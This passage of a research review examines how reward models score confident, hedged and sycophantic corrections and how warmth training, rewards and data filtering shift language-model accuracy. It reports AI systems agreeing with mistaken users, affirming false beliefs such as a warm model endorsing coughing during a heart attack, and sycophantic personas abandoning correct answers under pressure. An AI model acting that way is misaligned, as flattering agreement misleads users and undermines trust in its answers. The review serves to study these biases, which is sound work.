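| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

Under the formula that links reward scores to choices, a gap of 5.9 points implies that people would prefer the plain response to the hedged one more than 99% of the time. But the test was artificial, because the scored responses seem to have been only opening words, such as "I think it's", without the name of a capital city.

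Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind this reward model to find out where the bias came from. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Annotators disliked hedges but had no special liking for emphasis. In direct comparisons, they picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

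The annotators seem to penalize hedging much less than the reward model does. One likely reason is that the hedge made up nearly all of a test response, whereas it is a small part of a real answer, which people judge on many other grounds.

The sentence "Antibiotics don't cure flu" uses the wording that scored highest. Adding "I'm absolutely certain" would probably lower its score, and adding "I may be wrong" would lower it more.

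### The same answer with a different confidence rating

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a broader test than capital-city questions: RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a line to the end of each answer giving the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with high ratings from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction at the start explained the scale.

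Two of their tests used matched pairs, in which the answers were identical except for the rating. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher rating, both for the better answers, where this is reasonable, and for the worse ones. When the team gave the better answer a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

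Leng and colleagues then gave a reward model extra training on four copies of each pair: the preferred answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. The training penalty was

−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r is the reward score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The penalty shrinks when the reward model favours high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, the model did favour low confidence on rejected answers, and it ranked answers without ratings about as well as before.

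The remedy depends on the annotators' original choices being good. If they had preferred a persuasive falsehood, this training would teach the reward model to favour that falsehood when it came with a high confidence rating. The test also uses scores out of ten to express confidence, which experts don't usually do when they correct someone. It therefore shows that reward models respond to stated certainty, but not how they respond to the ways experts ordinarily express confidence.

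### What raters miss in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to testing that manner. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under various hidden instructions. One instruction was to answer assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another was to answer cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowd workers marked factual errors and were told they could check Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

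| Instruction to the language model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and knowledgeable | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words, as if to a child | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language, like an expert | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but Hosking and colleagues found about twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

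Technical vocabulary had little effect on the crowd workers' error counts. It was the assertive manner that seemed to put them off their guard.

The researchers' own figures are less certain. They checked 300 answers for factual errors across the five instructions and left out refusals, so each percentage is based on roughly 50 to 60 answers. The difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be partly chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But they found more errors than the crowd workers did under every instruction, and the gap was widest for the assertive answers.

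Answers rated as more assertive also received higher quality ratings from different people, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation overstates the effect of tone, because the assertiveness raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive whatever its tone.

These results suggest one way reward models could acquire a bias toward confident answers. People who compare answers quickly will sometimes choose a confident one without noticing that it is wrong, and the reward model learns from that choice. This is consistent with the finding that annotators have no special liking for phrases such as "I'm certain", because an answer can sound authoritative without mentioning how sure the writer is.

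### Five reward models and a hedged right answer

The most thorough study of hedging is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). It covers the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used and four newer ones, including the one that led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four quiz and exam collections on mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and academic subjects.

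For each question, the team compared direct answers ("The answer is...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argued that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect and direct

This ordering allows some penalty for hedging, because someone who knows the answer should say so, and needless doubt helps the reader little. But a hedged right answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and a wrong answer should lose fewer points if its author admits to being unsure.

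The reward models often ranked answers in the wrong order. When only the right answer contained a hedge, it scored higher than the wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Fall caused by the hedge | Fall after the correction described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
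| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The first column of percentages averages the results for the four collections. Picking at random would give 50%, so three of the five reward models did worse than chance when the right answer was hedged, and all five did on the mathematics questions.

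The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but it had little to lose because it was right only about half the time even without hedges. The newer models were more accurate without hedges, and their accuracy fell more when hedges were added.

The reward models also generally scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time in one general-knowledge collection.

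The reward models favoured direct answers almost as strongly on questions where they ranked a wrong answer above the right one as on those where they ranked the right answer higher. Their preference is therefore largely a response to the wording and depends little on whether the model can identify the right answer.

#### Removing the direction for hedging

Fein and colleagues corrected the bias without retraining the reward models. When a reward model reads an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state, and its last layer calculates the score from that list. The correction has three steps:

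1. Run pairs of hedged and direct answers through the reward model and record the hidden states.
2. Subtract the average hidden state for direct answers from the average for hedged ones. The result, rescaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer, remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along that direction, then calculate the score as usual.

The third step uses the formula

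h_new = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h extends along p. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and that hedging corresponded to the first. The direction p would be (1, 0), p · h would be 3, and the new hidden state would be (0, 4). The last layer would have no information left about hedging, but everything in the second number would remain.

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty (see the table's last column), and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected and original models preferred different answers in 257 of that test's comparisons, and a separate language model judged that the corrected models' preferred answers expressed more uncertainty. The direction therefore seems to capture hedging in general, not just one stock phrase.

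The correction reduced the penalty but also made Skywork-Llama-8B more likely to score needlessly hedged right answers above direct ones, which breaks the first part of the ideal ordering. Before the correction, when the model ranked the answers correctly, it scored the direct right answer above the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection. Afterwards it did so in only 59% to 74%. This may be a good tradeoff for a developer, since an unnecessary hedge does less damage than a confident error.

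A related test shows that stated confidence sometimes carries useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers, and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions where it could pick out the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, because it removed some useful information along with the bias.

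### When people prefer a less definite answer

Quiz questions have one right answer, so a direct reply is usually welcome. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that in more open conversations, the value of a definite answer depends on the setting.

The team used a program to find features to test instead of choosing them in advance. The program represented each answer as a list of numbers, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and searched each dataset for 32 recurring kinds of difference. A language model described each difference in words. The team then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

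| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in the rate of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, conversations with an AI assistant | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM, conversations that often concern contested values | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |

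The first feature covers both honest doubt and dodging the question, and people may have objected mainly to the dodging. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn to avoid all uncertainty.

The PRISM results are the clearest case here of confident wording scoring poorly. Many of those conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a flat statement of opinion may sound like taking sides. This is less of a problem for a doctor explaining how antibiotics work than for one telling somebody what to think about assisted dying, who might well lose approval by being too definite.

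### Contradicting a user who is wrong

Correcting someone means disagreeing with them as well as stating a fact. Sycophancy is the tendency to avoid such disagreement by agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, encouraged sycophancy.

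They collected 266 common misconceptions, about half from published sources and the rest from GPT-4. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of answer:

- A bare correction, which a person had written, said that the claim was wrong without giving details.
- An explained correction also said why it was wrong.
- A sycophantic answer agreed with the user and argued the point convincingly.

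The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the penalty for disagreement. The sycophantic answers were elaborate, and each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model. The bare corrections had neither advantage. A reward model that merely preferred fuller answers would also have favoured the sycophantic ones. Comparing the two kinds of correction is more informative, because adding reasons was enough to make the correction win in most cases. "Antibiotics don't cure flu" would probably lose on its own, but would have a much better chance with a sentence about viruses and bacteria.

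Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them was the user being corrected, and someone who has just been told their belief is false might rate the corrections lower.

Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a language model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. It chose fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, so the user's wishes can affect how much disagreement lowers an answer's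 score.

#### Reward models that know the right answer

A reward model may give a high score to agreement with a false claim only because it cannot identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues ruled this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a line in which the user suggested an answer, and checked which answer scored highest.

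| Reward model | Favoured agreeing with a user who was wrong | Favoured agreeing with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. All five fell well short of this when the user was wrong. The rates also varied by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with a mistaken user about three quarters of the time on the mathematics questions and about a quarter of the time in one general-knowledge collection.

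Sycophancy may explain only part of the OpenAssistant model's 63%. The model switched away from the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user had just suggested that answer, so adding any sentence seems to have disrupted its rankings. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it almost always agreed with users who were right and usually agreed with those who were wrong.

The answers in this test were short and equally direct, which removes the main weakness of the comparison with bare corrections. The user's statement could still change the ranking. The user put it mildly, saying only "I think the answer is...". A user who insisted might have had more influence, and one who sounded unreasonable might have had less.

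#### Why the same correction didn't work

Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy the same way they had removed the bias against hedging. They calculated a direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that disagreed, then deleted that direction from the hidden states.

This reduced harmful agreement, in which the reward model agrees with a mistaken user, in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question collection. But in 18 of the 20 it also reduced useful agreement, in which a user's correct suggestion leads the reward model to an answer it would otherwise have missed. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the reasoning questions, harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while useful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and harmful agreement rose.

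A hedge is visible in an answer's wording, but a reward model would have to know the facts to recognise mistaken agreement, because "Yes, that's right" looks the same whether the user is right or wrong.

Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on reward models' hidden states to separate hedged from direct answers. These reached an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. After the team removed a single direction from those states, a new classifier did little better than guessing. Classifiers trained to separate agreement with mistaken users from agreement with correct ones reached only 0.49 to 0.77, even before any direction was removed. The two kinds of agreement looked so similar inside the reward models that removing a single direction could not eliminate one and leave the other.

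This rules out one easy fix for sycophancy, but a developer could still train a reward model on examples in which the user is wrong and the response that corrects them is labeled as the better one.

#### How far preferences are to blame

Some of the bias comes from the preference data. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, which at least partly offsets the penalty an accurate correction receives for disagreeing with the user.

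Newer work suggests that preferences play an even smaller role in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared language models at successive stages of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training begins.

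Despite both results, a reward model that can identify the right answer but still scores the wrong one higher in a quarter of cases is a poor tool for correcting sycophancy, whatever caused the sycophancy. The results also make it unsafe to infer from a biased reward score that the score caused the assistant's behaviour.

### Is condescension penalised?

An answer can be confident and contradict the user without being condescending. The evidence on condescension itself consists mostly of developers' stated rules.

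In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using written principles, and those comparisons help train the reward model. In some of the principles it published for Claude in 2023, Anthropic tells the model to choose the more ethical or less harmful answer but to avoid answers that sound preachy, condescending or obnoxious. These principles are mainly about moral lectures, but a language model applying them might also mark down an assistant that corrected a factual error in the same superior tone.

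A written principle shows what a developer wants, but not how much the reward model lowers the score of a condescending answer, or whether the language model applying the principle can distinguish condescension from ordinary correction. Human annotators had difficulty making this distinction in newspaper comments. The principle may also have had little influence on factual answers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the data for Claude 2's reward model used AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness.

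Measured effects are scarcer, and none of the preferences that Movva and colleagues highlight isolates lecturing, talking down to or correcting the user. The closest preference comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which people discussed their values with a language model. They favoured answers that gave practical suggestions and did not turn the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. A one-standard-deviation increase in this feature multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.5.

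That could equally reflect a dislike of being lectured or a liking for practical advice, since the feature combines the two. People who ask for travel tips and get a discussion of overtourism may object because it is irrelevant, even if it is respectful. Tastes also differ between groups. Reddit users favoured answers with a critical stance, while the Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

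The stated rules disfavour condescension, but the measurements don't show whether reward models do. It is reasonable to expect a penalty, though of unknown size, because people choosing between two equally accurate answers will probably pick the one that doesn't talk down to them.

### What a firm correction gains and loses

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that antibiotics cure flu. A reward model will probably score a firm correction higher than a hedged one because it is more direct, but lower the score because the correction disagrees with the user. Nobody has measured the two effects together, and the published figures can't simply be added because one is a fall in accuracy and the other is a rate of agreement.

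Confidence gives a correction an advantage only over a hedged answer. A falsehood that the user would like to hear can be just as confident, as in "Yes, antibiotics cure flu." In Fein and colleagues' tests of agreement, both answers were direct, and the wrong one still scored higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

A hedged correction is at the greatest disadvantage because reward models penalise both the doubt and the disagreement, even though a careful expert might write exactly that about an open question. Adding "I may be wrong" to soften a correction would probably make reward models less likely to prefer it. Courtesy might work better. For example, "That's a common belief, but antibiotics only work on bacteria" softens the disagreement without expressing doubt, and reward models did not penalise that kind of politeness in any of these tests.

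When a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, the scores should favour assertive corrections over hesitant ones, which is nearly the reverse of the original suspicion. The danger is that an equally assertive answer that doesn't correct anything will score higher than both.

The bias towards agreeing with the user can help when a knowledgeable user corrects an assistant. When the user was right, the newer reward models favoured agreeing in 84% to 99.6% of cases. But the same bias also favours agreeing with a user who is confidently mistaken.

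### What quiz questions leave out

The results on hedging are so clear because they come from quiz questions, which have known right answers. This also limits how far the results apply, since much expert advice is about uncertain outcomes. Doubt adds nothing to a quiz answer such as "The answer is 42", but removing "probably" from "This drug probably won't help you, but see a doctor if the fever lasts" would make the advice less accurate. A reward model that penalises such a hedge makes a worse mistake than one that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" before a sum.

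False beliefs are also seldom as simple as a wrong quiz answer. Someone may have correctly been given antibiotics for a bacterial infection that followed flu, then wrongly concluded that antibiotics treat flu. A good correction would agree with part of that account. The tests by Fein and colleagues treat agreement as either right or wrong, so they can't show whether a reward model would value an answer that agrees with part of a claim and corrects the rest.

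Movva and colleagues studied ordinary conversation but removed questions with objectively correct answers, because accuracy might have outweighed everything else. Both studies therefore largely exclude ordinary conversations in which someone gets a fact wrong, which is when an expert is most likely to correct them. The best available substitute is the set of misconceptions collected by Sharma and colleagues. Their corrections varied in how much they explained, but not in how respectful they were.

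## What models learn when tone is rewarded or filtered

A reward model's preference for certain tones affects users only if training on its scores changes what a language model writes. The size of that change depends on how far training lets the language model move from its original behavior and on which answers it could already give.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before training, a language model answers a user's claim that antibiotics cure flu with a firm correction half the time. The other half, it gives an agreeable evasion, such as "Many people swear by them, and you know your own body best."

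With the usual penalty for drift, whose strength is β, a perfectly trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the evasion has a reward of 0, the correction's true reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.5. The evasion's weight is then 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.50 and the correction's is 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36, so the correction's share is 1.36 / 1.86, or 73%.

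If the reward model also deducts 1.0 for the correction's firm tone, the correction's reward falls to −0.5, its weight to 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.18, and its share to 27%. The model still has the same information about antibiotics, but it now usually gives an evasive answer.

In this example, any tone penalty above 0.5 outweighs the correction's true advantage and makes the evasion the more common answer. A smaller β makes the effect larger. With β at 0.1, the correction's share would be 99.3% without the tone penalty and 0.7% with it.

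The result also depends on the model having only two possible answers. Suppose it can also give a courteous correction, which is as good as the firm one and receives no tone penalty, and that it initially gives each of the three answers equally often.

| Answer | Share without the tone penalty | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm correction | 42% | 9% |
| Courteous correction | 42% | 67% |
| Agreeable evasion | 16% | 24% |

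The user now gets a correction 76% of the time, down from 84%. The penalty mostly changes how the model corrects the user when it can do so courteously, and mostly removes the correction when it can't. Real models choose among countless answers and never reach the mathematical ideal, so only experiments can show which effect occurs.

### Training models to sound warm

The best-known experiment trained models on examples instead of rewards. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close, supportive friend, under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes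 of Llama.

After two passes through the data, the models gave answers that human raters found warmer than before. The team also used a score that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases like "my friend said" with how likely it is to follow phrases like "the stranger said".

Both versions of each model then answered questions with known answers, 125 from the disinformation set and 500 from each of the others.

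| Question set | Subject | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract is larger than the average for any of the four sets and presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

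The gap widened when the user was wrong. The team added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. When the user expressed sadness, the gap widened to 11.9 points even without a false belief. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

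The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example on a web page with the same title. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models say that the claim is a hoax. A warm model called coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". This courteous falsehood is dangerous because someone who believed it might delay calling an ambulance.

#### Warmth or fine-tuning?

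Fine-tuning for any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well in general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

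The most informative check was to train three of the models, Qwen-32b, the larger Llama and GPT-4o, on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The cold style is fairly close to a brusque expert's, and learning it did little or no harm to accuracy.

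The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), explains that GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes while adding warmth, most of them would probably have remained in the cold replies too. Factual mistakes in the training data therefore probably don't explain the warm models' errors.

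The check is weaker for GPT-4o, which the final version of the paper added. Its cold training was unstable, so the team used a learning rate multiplier of 0.1 instead of the 0.25 they used for its warm training. The cold GPT-4o may have stayed accurate partly because training changed it less.

Cold replies also have a style of their own, so training on them doesn't show what the conversations do to a model without a change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, once on the original replies and once on warm rewrites. The table shows their results averaged across the three models.

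| Test | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% | 46% | 55% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On average, the original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual questions.

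Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their three largest models. Shi and colleagues used only small models and trained them on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may deteriorate after any training of this kind, while larger ones may deteriorate mainly when the replies are warm. Training a large model on the original replies would help settle the question.

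Shi and colleagues also tested how often their models agreed with users, but the models already sided with the user in about 94% to 96% of cases before training, so they had little room to get worse.

Their second experiment is less favourable to warmth than their title suggests. GPT-4o answered 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone suited to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for prompts that tempt a model to agree with the user. On the honesty test, models trained on the always-warm answers scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for those trained on the varied tones. However, the always-warm models did as well or slightly better on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o also wrote new answers for each version, so the two sets may have differed in substance as well as tone.

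#### Can a model be warm and still disagree?

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of their models written instructions to be warm, without any training. Errors tended to rise again, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. Written instructions can also protect accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told a small Llama model to put accuracy first and never let warmth lead it to agree with a wrong claim, its honesty score rose from 50% to 85%. It still sided with the user 77% of the time on the agreement test, down from 96%.

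*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. All four were about equally accurate on neutral exam questions, but in longer conversations where the user challenged the answers, the objective persona finished with 81.9% accuracy and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. The sycophantic persona could answer correctly but gave up its answers under pressure, much like the model in the worked example that has the information about antibiotics but evades the question.

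*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 open models and found that agreeable personas were much more strongly linked to sycophancy in some than in others. Some evidence also suggests that training can separate warmth from compliance. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that learned empathetic conversation with a disagreeable persona became both warmer and safer. That result concerns safety, though, and a model that refuses a dangerous request may still endorse a false belief about flu.

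### Rewarding supportiveness

Two experiments come closer to the worked example because they used rewards. In the larger one, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* used Claude Opus to write grading guides for 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness penalised challenges to the user's position.

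For each value, the team trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that followed the guide and one with a judge that favoured the opposite value. They then measured how often each copy agreed with a user when it should have objected.

| Judge used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Favours the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favours the opposite | 36.9% |

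The difference was small but had the same direction for all 20 values. It grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to nearly 3 points after 1,000. It was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

The team chose these values from 3,602 candidates because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Among 20 values drawn at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it, so rewarding a kind-sounding value doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The risk seems to come from guides that define kindness as not contradicting people, and a developer could find and delete such a definition before training.

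Shi and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model mainly for empathy. Its answers became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single training run.

### Separate rewards for politeness and refutation

He and colleagues gave politeness a reward of its own when they built MisinfoCorrect, the program that writes polite corrections of false claims about vaccines. It uses a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The program first learned to imitate corrections from Twitter and from students. It then wrote replies of its own to false tweets and received a reward for each:

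reward = a × politeness + b × refutation + c × evidence + d × fluency + e × relevance

The reward combined five scores, using weights that the developers chose. Three classifiers scored politeness, whether the reply rejected the tweet's claim, and whether it gave supporting evidence. The fluency score depended on how predictable the wording was to GPT-2, and the relevance score on how similar the reply was to the tweet. Training minimised −reward × log P(reply given tweet), which makes replies with high rewards more likely.

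To find out what each of the three main rewards contributed, He and colleagues also trained versions with only one of them.

| Reward used in training | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 |
| Politeness only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 |
| Refutation only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 |
| Evidence only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| All five | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 |

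The politeness reward alone produced courteous replies that were less likely to reject the false claim or give evidence against it. The refutation reward alone made replies less polite and also less likely to give evidence. With all the rewards together, the program beat the unrewarded version on politeness, refutation and evidence, which is possible when a model has a courteous way to correct people.

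#### Do separate rewards avoid the trade-off?

By these measures they did, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the total is a sum and a gain in politeness can offset a loss elsewhere. Compared with no reward, the politeness reward alone raised politeness by 0.079 but lowered refutation by 0.107 and evidence by 0.066. If developers gave politeness more than about 2.2 times the weight of each of the other two, the sum of these three terms would favour the politer but weaker replies. With separate scores, developers can at least see such a loss, which they can't with a single preference score. They could also require a minimum refutation score before counting politeness.

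The same classifiers produced both the rewards and the scores in the table, so the program may partly have learned which phrases they score highly. It's also unclear how good the politeness classifier was. The paper reports a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.80, which can't all be right because F1 always lies between precision and recall.

The rewards improved classifier scores more clearly than human ratings. Human judges preferred MisinfoCorrect's reply to a real tweet in 76% of the cases where both judges agreed, which isn't surprising when so many real corrections were rude. The more relevant comparison is with the same kind of model trained without rewards. The judges preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 cases and the unrewarded model in 11, a difference that could easily be chance, and rated the two equal in 15.

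No part of the reward checks whether a reply is true. The evidence classifier only detects supporting sentences, so a polite reply that cited an invented vaccine trial might score well. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this risk in *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation*. Their program searches about 1.1 million articles on COVID-19 and passes the most relevant to a language model. Training rewards the model for using this evidence, being factual and polite, and refuting the claim. They also found that earlier generators often copied the style of their training replies and did worse on unfamiliar material.

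Retrieval gives the program real findings to cite, which should help. But the reward model learned from people's yes-or-no judgements of qualities such as factuality and politeness, so it could still reward an error that those people found convincing.

### Filtering the training data

Rewards change how often a model gives answers it can already produce. Filtering happens earlier, when a developer scores the training text and discards anything that scores above a threshold, so the model never sees it.

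The debate about these side effects goes back to at least 2021. Hartmann and colleagues name Welbl and colleagues (2021) among those who reported filtering training data with Perspective. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2021), who report that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African-American English, writing about LGBTQIA+ people and reclaimed slurs, which makes models worse at understanding the communities that write this way. Both papers predate today's models by several generations, but their concern about what a filter removes along with the abuse applies to any classifier.

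Perspective influenced much more than filtering. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 were critiques, and they sorted the other 223 by use.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it against other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

In the 140 papers that make up the last three groups, researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool, so its errors could become part of their results. Some also used its scores to label new datasets, which then served as training data for other classifiers and language models.

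#### One error in three places

Researchers have often treated Perspective scores above 0.7 as toxic. If Perspective gave the reply "It's false that women are too stupid to vote" a score of 0.75 because of the insult it rejects, the reply would count as toxic under that threshold.

1. **Labelling.** A research team uses Perspective to label a dataset, and the reply gets the label "toxic". A new classifier trained on the dataset learns to flag similar replies.
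2. **Filtering.** A developer removes everything above 0.7 from a training corpus. The language model sees fewer replies that restate an insult in order to reject it.
3. **Grading.** Another team uses Perspective to grade the finished model. If the model writes such a reply, its toxicity score gets worse. A model that changes the subject gets a better one.

The final grade makes the filter look successful only because both contain the same mistake. An independent measure, such as human labels, could expose it.

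Researchers have measured parts of this process. After Jigsaw updated Perspective, one team used the new version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular collection for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark, although the models hadn't changed, so Perspective's judgements clearly affect the grades. However, Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the full loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature survey. They haven't measured how much an error grows from one step to the next.

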